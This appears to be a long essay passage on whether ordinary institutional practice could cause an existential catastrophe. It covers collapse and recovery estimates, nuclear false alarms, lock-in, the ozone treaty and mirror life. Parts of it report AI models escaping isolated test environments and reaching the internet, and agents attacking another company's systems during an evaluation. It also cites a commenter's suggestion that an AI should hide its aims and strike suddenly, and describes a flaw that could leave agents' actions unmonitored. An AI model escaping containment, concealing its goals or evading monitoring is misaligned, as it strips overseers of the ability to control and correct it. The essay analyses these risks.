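Relying on advice can make people less able to act alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model in which the options a person can secure alone may shrink as the adviser's influence grows. For instance, a small business owner who lets AI negotiate every contract for ten years might lose the skills and contacts needed to negotiate without it, even if every contract was good. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser also changes what its user wants.

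### What the data can and cannot show

The evidence is best on how automation could affect taxes. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, built an economic model and fitted it to 2023 data from the European Union, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Workers' share of income in each sector falls by the same number of percentage points.

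The economy grows by 12 per cent as a result, but the government deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of total output if public services keep up with demand. Almost all of the rise in the deficit comes from the shift towards income that governments tax more lightly, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If governments instead hold the real level of public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 points.

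These results support the claim that automation can move the tax base away from wages. They don't suggest that governments would stop needing workers, because the changes are small and most income tax would still come from people. Bastani and colleagues also assume a given amount of automation rather than predicting it, and they leave out any rise in unemployment, which could increase benefit payments and the deficit.

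One result resembles a mild form of relative disempowerment. In every scenario for the EU as a whole, governments could offset the added pressure on their budgets by letting benefits rise only with prices or wages. Recipients would be no poorer, but their share of a growing economy would shrink.

Wages and employment are harder to interpret. In the main version of the model, wages rise even as workers' share of income falls. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified projection in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages therefore wouldn't rule out their scenario, and a fall in workers' share of income wouldn't be enough to confirm it. By several measures, that share has fallen by a few percentage points in the United States since about 2000, and the decline began long before today's AI could have caused it.

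Data on how people use AI have a similar limit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies signs of disempowerment in people's real conversations with language models. It calls this disempowerment "situational", as distinct from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A person who relies too heavily on a chatbot today can still stop using it, and still has a vote and a job. The two kinds could be connected if people who hand their judgement to AI outcompete those who don't, because more of the economy's work would then reflect values that the people producing it don't hold.

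Economic statistics were not designed to measure who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Mohseni would measure how much AI systems still depend on people for what they need, including labour, chips and power. If workers at power stations and chip factories could still stop AI systems, people would have considerable leverage even if their share of national income had fallen.

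## What would make a systemic failure permanent

Systemic failures are common, but societies have recovered from the ones on record. This is the most serious objection to the claim that ordinary institutional practice could lead to existential catastrophe. A script about collapse by the YouTube channel A Happier World gives several examples. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, but the population had recovered two centuries later. Within days of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, a bank had reopened and a few trains were running, and the city regained its population within a decade. No collapse in history has killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

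*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) describes archaeological research by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to estimate how populations rose and fell over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Even 2,000 years would be a short delay for a species that might last a million years.

These recoveries all began with advantages that a worldwide failure might remove. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help rebuild it, and the plague left Europe's fields and tools intact. Riris and colleagues also found that societies with more frequent declines tended to recover faster, and Jehn points out that modern civilisation has had little practice at recovering.

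### A chain of three steps

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a severe systemic failure this century, a 10 per cent chance that such a failure becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance that humanity then never recovers. These figures are invented. The chance of all three is

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent, about 1 in 3,300. If the result were extinction, that would still amount to 2.4 million expected deaths among eight billion people.

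The disagreement is mainly about the chance that recovery fails. Being certain of a severe failure would raise the total only to 0.1 per cent. We have some historical evidence about how often systems fail and a little about how far failures spread, but none about recovery from a catastrophe that damaged the whole world at once. If one expert put the chance of failed recovery at 0.01 per cent and another put it at 10 per cent, their totals would differ by a factor of a thousand, and we would have no past case to test their estimates against.

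Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead when the steps have a common cause. Suppose nobody knows whether modern society is robust or fragile, and each is equally likely.

| Chance of | If society is robust | If society is fragile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe failure | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Its becoming a global catastrophe | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Recovery then failing | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
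| All three | 0.0002% | 0.171% | 0.086% |

The averages are the same as before, but the true chance of all three is almost three times as high. A severe failure would be a sign that society was fragile, which makes the next step more likely than the average suggests. Harms can also make each other worse directly. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power as examples of AI harms that could interact this way. Links between steps can also reduce the danger, for instance if a bad failure frightens governments into storing more food.

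The chain also leaves out some ways for harm to become permanent. A breakdown might release something deadlier, such as nuclear weapons. Or a society might lose control of its future without a global catastrophe first, if its institutions settled into a harmful form that nobody could change.

### Missiles kept ready to launch

Russia and the United States both keep the option of launch-on-warning, a standing plan to fire nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so a country that waits may lose them. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. Once officers have checked the warning, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch.

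For each country, the plan is a precaution that makes a surprise attack less tempting. But it also makes each country's survival depend on the other's sensors. Under this plan, a false alarm could start a war even if every officer obeyed the rules, and the disaster would then belong under "followed". It is disputed whether the plan is good practice even by military standards, and the former US defence secretary William Perry has argued for abandoning it.

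In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm the following June. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds apparently caused a Soviet satellite system to report the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

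Each alarm had a different cause, so fixing one fault did not prevent the next alarm. It is much harder to say how close any of them came to starting a war. In the American cases, staff checked other sensors, as the system requires, and found no attack. Petrov's superiors might also have waited for confirmation if he had reported the missiles as real. If each of these three alarms had carried a 20 per cent chance of a launch, the chance of getting through all three without one would still have been about even. The same doubt applies to the near misses that Sagan studied.

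A false alarm would be most dangerous when leaders already expected an attack. A financial or political breakdown could therefore make nuclear war more likely just by straining relations between nuclear-armed countries.

Whether such a war could be existential depends largely on how it would affect the climate. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter. In some models, the resulting famine could kill billions. In others, much less smoke rises high enough to do this. Even in a severe nuclear winter, parts of the Southern Hemisphere might still be able to grow food, so much of the dispute is about what would happen to the survivors.

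### Would anyone survive a collapse?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considers three cases of collapse and judges how likely each is to cause extinction within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water and government, stop working for more than six months.

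| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, and severe climate change such as nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors would have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, in which leftover food and goods kept some of them alive while they learned to farm or fish. She expects this to last between a year and a decade in the mildest case. Many would not need to learn, because one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already. As evidence against her view, she notes that fit, trained and well-supplied European explorers have starved in places where local people lived well. For example, more than a hundred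 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the number of separate groups that would all have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If each group's survival is independent of the others', the chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth, so one surviving group might be enough. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

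Independence matters here for the same reason it did when ten institutions adopted one method. If there were a 2 per cent chance that a common cause, such as a nuclear winter lasting much longer than expected, would kill every group, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 50. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her calculations too optimistic. She expects scattered groups to face mostly different troubles, but says a nuclear winter would affect all of them to some extent.

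She describes her work as a first step. Her analysis of survival in the first years took her five to ten hours and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. Her conclusions also don't cover a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. They make it hard to assume that a collapse would lead straight to extinction, but they can't show that humanity would recover.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

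In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considered whether civilization would recover if the survivors' descendants went back to hunting and gathering. She published it as a draft and warned that parts were probably wrong. She expected farming to return quickly in a stable climate because it had begun independently in several regions after the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China could have industrialized much earlier, while others think Britain had an unusual combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

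Her best guess was that getting from farming to industry would take about 10,000 years if history started again. She then estimated that surviving goods, knowledge and institutions would make the process 3 to 90 times faster, cutting it to between 100 and 3,700 years. If Britain had been very lucky to industrialise when it did, recovery would take 1,000 to 33,000 years. She put the odds of recovery before a natural disaster ended humanity at 97 to 99.99 per cent.

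Those odds are less reassuring than they look because they assume that people will eventually industrialise if nothing kills them first, which her critics doubt. The faster timetable also depends heavily on Rodriguez's guess, which she calls very speculative, that surviving institutions and values would speed up recovery by a factor of 5 to 10. Without it, her other estimates would allow anything from about half the original speed to nine times faster. By 2022 she had also come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

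Critics also point to depleted resources. Jehn notes that much of the easily accessible coal and metal is gone. One reply to Rodriguez's draft argued that expensive fuel and minerals might prevent recovery, not just delay it, because if output never grew faster than the population, people would consume any gains and have nothing left to invest. A Happier World thinks that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without accessible coal, and gives this as another reason to close coal plants now.

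Rodriguez answers that survivors could find substitutes. They could use charcoal, which burns hotter than coal, build water wheels and windmills, and melt down scrap from abandoned cities. But charcoal would require a lot of forest, and the scrap would eventually run out. She thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but is much less confident about recovery from many collapses.

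Societies can lose knowledge even when things made with it survive. The people of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, once lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Knowledge of how to make concrete was mostly lost until 1824, although the concrete Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because few pupils surpass their teachers and there are few teachers to learn from.

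Rodriguez thinks books would make the difference between a temporary failure and a permanent one. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and about 80,000 of them are in countries with very dry regions that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After the Second World War, the president of Harvard asked his chief librarian to consider microfilming books for a future civilisation. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, but the two dropped the idea, partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive anyway. Books are a poor substitute for practical training, though, since a survivor could learn from one why surgeons wash their hands but not how to operate.

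Estimates of recovery time vary widely. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft suggested about 200 years, because survivors would already know that aircraft and electricity were possible and would have diagrams to follow. Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take around 5,000 years, assuming good conditions at every stage. He thinks survivors would probably recover to a pre-industrial level but is quite uncertain whether they would get further. For existential risk, the difference between 200 and 5,000 years matters much less than the chance that recovery never happens.

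Haydn Belfield considers the same question in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. In his summary, he writes that a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be unrecoverable, but that neither can be ruled out. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for humanity's future than today's.

The September 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* is less pessimistic. Its author used an AI model to compile a list of 74 major civilisations and found about four independent origins of democracy: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois, and among the Tlaxcalans. The author calls this weak evidence but expects at least some democracy to reappear if several dozen independent societies survive. Bad values could still become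 permanent, according to the post, if a totalitarian government took over the world, or if people built advanced AI while their values were temporarily worse and locked those values into it.

### When each loss causes another

Recovery can also fail if a disaster takes away what people need to respond to it. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a gang that gradually takes over a city. The gang frightens witnesses and bribes the police, which makes its next crimes easier to commit and harder to punish. In such a disempowerment spiral, people may lose the ability to understand the threat, act against it or coordinate with each other. The failure of a telephone network, for example, could damage all three abilities.

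Suppose a country has 100 crews, each able to repair one electricity substation a month, and 60 substations break down every month. Each one that stays broken puts a crew out of action. If a storm leaves 70 crews, they can keep up. But if it leaves 50, they fall ten repairs short, so the next month there are only 40 crews. Those 40 fall 20 short, which leaves 20 crews, and a month later there are none. The growing backlog would make this worse. The country passed the point of no return when it dropped below 60 crews, although half of the original 100 were still working.

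Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt conclude that people should worry less about how a catastrophe ends and more about when it becomes impossible to stop. In the example, a neighbour could prevent the collapse by lending ten crews straight after the storm, as the Bank of England did when it stopped the selling spiral in gilts. If the same storm struck every country, none would have crews to lend.

Most spirals stop before everything is gone. People without electricity can still burn wood and draw water from wells, and farming villages outlived the Western Roman Empire. A spiral causes permanent harm only if people lack the resources or knowledge to rebuild from the level at which it stops.

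Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no "tight argument" that most existential risks work this way. One reason they give is that if things go very wrong against people's wishes, people must have lost some power. That is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that each loss caused the next. A sudden AI takeover might not involve a spiral, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that an AI system would do better to hide its aims and strike suddenly, since the public would probably react to a gradual loss of power.

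### What could hold a bad order in place?

Lock-in is a state of society that the people living in it can no longer change. An oppressive government that lasts a century isn't locked in if its subjects' grandchildren can overthrow it. If a government had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual chance of ending would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million.

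No government has come close to being permanent. Leaders die and their successors quarrel, rival countries invade, soldiers change sides, and inventions shift power from one group to another. A permanent order would have to govern the whole world or be strong enough to resist every outsider. Its rulers would need to stop opposition without depending on people who might join it, and their aims would have to last long after they died. The system would also have to keep working through famines, accidents and its own mistakes.

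Advanced AI could make this easier to achieve, because rulers would no longer depend on police who might refuse an order. An AI system could also preserve a ruler's instructions in identical copies as long as somebody maintained the machines. But the machines could fail, and copies that learned from different experiences might start to disagree. Nobody has shown that such a system could remain stable for even a few centuries.

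These requirements also make it unlikely that rulers would lock in a world in ruins. In *Irrecoverable collapse*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant asked whether a totalitarian world government would need technology so advanced that humanity must already have recovered. This objection seems right. A collapse might spread the values that later led to lock-in, but a government could make them permanent only after people had rebuilt a great deal.

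Lock-in might also happen without a ruler, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Competition like that among the 21 firms only weakly locks in a practice on its own, because the firms could still agree to stop. The practice would be much harder to reverse if it also took away their ability to negotiate or enforce an agreement. A treaty that needs every member's consent to amend is also hard to change, but its members can usually leave.

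Institutions could have respectable reasons to adopt many of the systems that permanent control would require. A city might install cameras to catch thieves, and a ministry might automate its inspections to save money. If a dictator later used these systems to seize permanent power, the seizure itself would breach accepted standards, so the case would support only the modest claim that normal practice leaves society more vulnerable. The stronger claim, that normal practice can itself lead to catastrophe, requires a scenario in which people give up control through decisions that are acceptable at every step.

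### Who decides what counts as a lost future?

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they might disagree about whether an outcome was an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that any definition based on humanity's lost potential depends on contestable values. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would belong in the same broad category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect many people would find this strange.

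Their criticism hardly affects the danger of extinction, because most people agree that extinction would be terrible. The criticism affects failed recovery more. A permanent return to farming would be a catastrophe to someone who hoped humanity would settle other planets, but perhaps not to someone who cared mainly about equality or virtue. Lock-in is the most contested case. People who value self-government could regard a comfortable society run by AI as a disaster, while people who value only well-being might welcome it.

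One way to avoid this disagreement is to treat losing the ability to choose as the catastrophe itself. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to decide what its potential is, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know which risks to remove until they have some idea of which futures are worth keeping. Most people would also welcome some permanent restrictions, such as one that stopped their descendants from bringing back slavery.

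Cremer and Kemp accept that there may be futures that almost everyone would reject. An obvious candidate is a world in which most people suffer under a government they can never remove. People could agree to prevent that world without agreeing on an ideal society, but they couldn't do the same for the comfortable version of gradual disempowerment.

They propose separating the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are desirable. A single figure for existential risk, such as the 0.03 per cent above, combines the two. Separate estimates of the chances of extinction, of never regaining industry, and of permanently losing self-government would be clearer. Readers could then decide which of these to count as existential catastrophes.

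## Whether institutions would correct the failure in time

People usually respond when they see trouble coming, so anyone who argues that ordinary practice could cause an existential catastrophe has to explain why people would not respond, or would respond too late. A correction takes five steps, and the cases so far include a failure at each one.

| Step | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
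| A warning appears | The danger gives no sign until it is too late | Cracks in the Aloha aircraft joined up between inspections |
| Someone recognises it | People see the sign but do not act on its meaning | Scientists had linked the corn trait to blight years before the epidemic |
| Someone has authority to act | Those who understand the danger cannot order a change | The Bank of England did not directly regulate the LDI funds |
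| Others go along | Those who keep the practice gain an advantage | Any of the 21 firms could profit by breaking an agreement |
| The remedy works in time | The damage spreads faster than the repair | CrowdStrike's correction could not reach most computers that had already crashed |

Suppose that in any given year, four of these steps each have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, but the chance that others would go along is only 10 per cent. The chance of a correction that year is then about 7 per cent. If each year's attempt were independent of the others, the chance of at least one correction in 30 years would be 87 per cent, so a slow danger would probably be corrected.

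But the attempts are not independent. A company that refuses an agreement this year because it would lose customers will probably refuse next year for the same reason. Extra time helps most when something changes in the meantime, such as the government or the price of a substitute.

### Forecasts that leave out the response

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming, a tendency he calls "sleepwalk bias". One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that people confuse predictions with warnings. If a practice has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster when nobody changes it, and there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will change it in time, a person warning about the practice can truthfully cite the 20 per cent figure, but the overall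 chance of disaster is 2 per cent.

The millennium bug, for example, might have made many computer programs fail when 1999 became 2000, because they stored years as two digits. Organisations spent years repairing the programs, and little went wrong. But some countries that did much less also had few failures, so it is hard to say how much the repairs prevented.

Schubert's argument allows that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. Canada's northern cod fishery, for example, collapsed in the early 1990s despite warnings of overfishing. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble because people forget most warnings that weren't followed by disaster.

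His point is a good reason to discount stories like the Production Web, in which governments watch the danger grow for years without stopping it. Jedlička makes a similar complaint about forecasts of AI. The point has less force against a flaw that nobody has noticed, because people can't respond to a danger they don't foresee.

### The ozone layer and air travel

The best example of a successful correction is the response to ozone loss caused by CFCs. Using these chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans was sound by the standards of the time, because they were neither toxic nor flammable, unlike many of the alternatives. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over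 Antarctica. A satellite had also recorded very low readings, but the software had flagged them as possible errors.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it several times. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in the 2060s.

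The history of CFCs supports both the argument that normal institutional practices can cause global harm and the argument that institutions can correct it. Careful companies used an approved product all over the world, and the combined harm was global. The Montreal Protocol then solved the problem of the 21 firms by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and paying poorer countries to switch. This was easier because a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes.

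Luck also helped limit the damage to the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have chosen bromine compounds, which destroy ozone far more effectively. The world could then have had a year-round ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

Air travel became safer through many small corrections. According to researchers at MIT, about one passenger boarding in 350,000 ended in death in 1968–77. By 2018–22 the figure was about one in 13.7 million, a roughly 39-fold drop. Investigators publish the causes of each crash, and regulators can then require changes to similar aircraft everywhere.

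Aviation could learn this way because a crash kills hundreds of people at most and leaves the rest of the industry intact. Let r be the chance that any given failure is one from which nobody recovers. If people never reduced r, the average number of survivable failures before the final one would be

(1 − r) / r

If one failure in 1,000 were unrecoverable, people would have an average of 999 earlier failures to learn from, compared with one if half were unrecoverable. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence that institutions can correct frequent, limited failures, but weak evidence about whether they can correct existential ones.

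### Would AI spread slowly enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a reason to expect more time to correct a failure with AI. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, though by "normal" they do not mean small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. In O'Reilly's summary, the pace of adoption sets the pace of change, and adoption depends on money, infrastructure and how quickly people can adapt.

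"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience as the main defence against catastrophic risks, so that society can absorb harms it fails to predict. It also warns that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For instance, a government might let only a few companies build advanced AI, and everyone would then depend on the same few models.

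Critics reply that AI is spreading unusually fast, partly because employees can start using chatbots before their employers approve. The 2026 critique *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of these criticisms in later essays. In one, from May 2025, they argue that no threshold of AI ability will bring sudden effects. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restated their view that a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effects on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on the systems' power lie outside them.

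This reply does not easily account for events in 2026, when OpenAI agents that had not yet been deployed to customers attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent with a route to the internet already counts as deployed, but then a rule that applied only to products on sale would take effect too late.

Their view also does not address much of the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which adoption itself causes the harm. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice the harm and negotiate, and they would keep some leverage in the meantime, but it would not change what each firm gains by automating.

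### Mirror life

Biologists recently began to address a danger before it existed. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article by 38 scientists, called for a broad discussion of its dangers and a halt to work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which might evade the defences of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked.

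Research on mirror life initially looked like good science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 meeting where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting, high-risk ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite, and the foundation awarded researchers about $4 million that year. Chinese and German funders supported related projects. Scientists later warned in a technical report that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default if nobody raised serious concerns (Zadeh, *The Doomsday Organism*).

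In 1992 chemists warned that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life, but the idea seemed too remote to worry about. By 2019 it was less remote, and specialists still did not know how far other fields had progressed. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the meeting, told Ornes that "there was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

The correction began outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation studying catastrophic biological risks, started funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019 to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist, hoping to hear he was wrong. Relman consulted other leading experts, and none could reassure him. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the danger. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and was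 embarrassed that she had not raised the risks first.

It is encouraging that scientists gave up a project they found thrilling. The ordinary way of funding research is less reassuring, because the usual process approved the work, and people reconsidered it only when a foundation with an unusual interest in catastrophes prompted them to.

Several institutions have since acted. Funders including the Sloan Foundation have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for creating mirror organisms.

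The American rule took effect through funding, and the policy states that stopping all such research by US entities would need further legislation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published after a meeting of researchers and policymakers in Singapore in late September 2026, notes that there is still no binding global ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that a code of conduct and voluntary commitments could be steps toward one. Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough without lasting policy.

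Restraint can also weaken with time. In 2017, the United States lifted a three-year pause on funding for risky virus experiments. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security, told Zadeh that a burst of papers appeared as soon as the pause ended. It seemed to her that the work had continued during the pause.

Scientists also disagree about which research to stop. Some want to stop before building a component that could make useful medicines but would bring mirror life much closer, while others think a ban on it would be hasty. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger itself, telling Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage".

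Experiments could safely settle some of this disagreement. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed low-risk ones, such as testing whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria. But nobody could test how mirror bacteria would spread in the wild without first making them.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject the usual approach of watching for trouble and adapting, because they expect few reliable early signs. They also warn that the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. In 2024, scientists thought mirror life was at least a decade away, which leaves time to agree on a ban.

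If the danger is real, mirror life is a case where accepted practice was heading towards catastrophe and people noticed in time to stop it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Nobody earns money from mirror life, no institution depends on it, and researchers can pursue many of the medical benefits of mirror molecules without it. An industry asked to give up its main product would have far more to lose.

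### The training pauses of 2026

AI developers have such a product, and in 2026 some briefly stopped work on it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. Anthropic announced the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

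OpenAI had to pause training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting.

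These pauses are some evidence that institutions would correct themselves, because a company under heavy competitive pressure twice stopped valuable work. The September pause followed an incident the company had already contained. Airlines learn from near misses in the same way, and with AI the alternative is to wait until something much worse happens.

But both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, and the first came after its agents had compromised systems outside the company. The second escape came about a month after the first announcement, so the first round of repairs was not enough. OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to continue. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of agents' actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organizations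 that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The five steps were also easier here than they would be for most of the dangers the argument describes. An escape is a clear warning, and a company can stop its own training without anyone else's agreement. But a ministry that gradually hands its decisions to software may never have an incident that makes it pause.

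### When there is little to learn from

Institutions can correct a failure and then undo the correction when no disaster follows. In 2006, California set up mobile hospitals and a stockpile of ventilators because it was worried about bird flu. No bird flu pandemic came, and in 2011, during a budget crisis and nine years before COVID-19, the state stopped paying to maintain them. Anyone who wanted to keep the funding had to justify it by pointing to a disaster that had not happened.

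*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* also argues that a complex society has far more ways to fail than to keep working. A commenter replied that, by this logic, it should be very easy to wipe out mosquitoes. Mosquitoes survive because they reproduce quickly in many separate places, so a local disaster leaves plenty alive elsewhere.

The economist Robin Hanson worries that human societies are losing that advantage. For most of history, the world had thousands of distinct cultures. Those with harmful customs tended to shrink, be conquered or copy their neighbours, so useful customs spread even when nobody understood why they worked. Today, Hanson argues, elites around the world share much of one culture, which changes quickly and rarely faces a rival. Wealth and peace also let a society survive long after it adopts a harmful custom. He calls the result cultural drift, and his main example is the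 fall in birth rates almost everywhere.

If Hanson is right, uniformity weakens the second step of correction, since people often recognise a bad practice by seeing someone do better without it. It also weakens the last step, because there may be no working alternative to copy, as Liu and colleagues feared.

His argument probably overstates how much learning depends on cultures dying out. Governments phased out CFCs because of chemistry and measurements, without waiting for a society to fail from using them. Conquest and famine were also terrible ways to learn, and they favored customs that helped win wars as well as customs that improved people's lives.

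Hanson's own example also suggests an outcome other than extinction. Some religious communities, such as the Amish, still have large families, and he expects groups like them to grow as others shrink. This change might bring down the present civilisation, but some people would survive and live by different customs. Whether that would count as an existential catastrophe depends on what one values in humanity's future.

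### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to deliberately keep some variety in methods. Suppose nine of the ten institutions adopt the better method, which has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of failing in all of them at once, while one keeps an older method that has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing. If the two methods share no weakness, the chance of losing all ten in a year drops from 0.5 per cent to 0.005 per cent. The expected number of failures a year rises only from 0.05 to 0.055.

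That is a hundredfold reduction in exchange for a small disadvantage, but one institution bears all of that disadvantage. Its managers would have to explain to customers why they were using a method twice as likely to fail, so the other institutions would need to compensate it. If the other nine failed, the survivor would also have to be able to serve everyone else, or at least teach them.

Slack, such as spare staff, supplies and time, helps with dangers that nobody has identified. Governments cut it because its cost is visible every year, while its benefit may not appear for decades. A reserve would be harder to cut if it were managed by a body with its own income and a legal duty to maintain it, but this would also make it harder to shrink a reserve that was too large.

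Independent investigation costs less than some other ways of correcting failures. International aviation rules say that the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the United States has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976. Staff are more willing to admit mistakes when reports are confidential and investigators don't assign blame, although the public may feel that the people responsible have escaped punishment. Similar bodies for AI or finance would need access to company records and the freedom to publish, and they would still mostly discover dangers that had already caused an incident.

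High-reliability organisations can deal with internal dangers, but dangers that arise between organisations need rules for the whole system, as in macroprudential regulation. Setting these rules well requires an authority with enough reach and knowledge, and a regulator's mistake affects every organisation that the rules cover.

### When the remedy becomes the standard

A remedy that everyone has to adopt could therefore become the next shared weakness. This happened on a modest scale with the ozone treaty. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. As use of HFCs grew, governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase them down. The original remedy was still well worth it, and the treaty's regular meetings gave governments a way to deal with the problem it had created.

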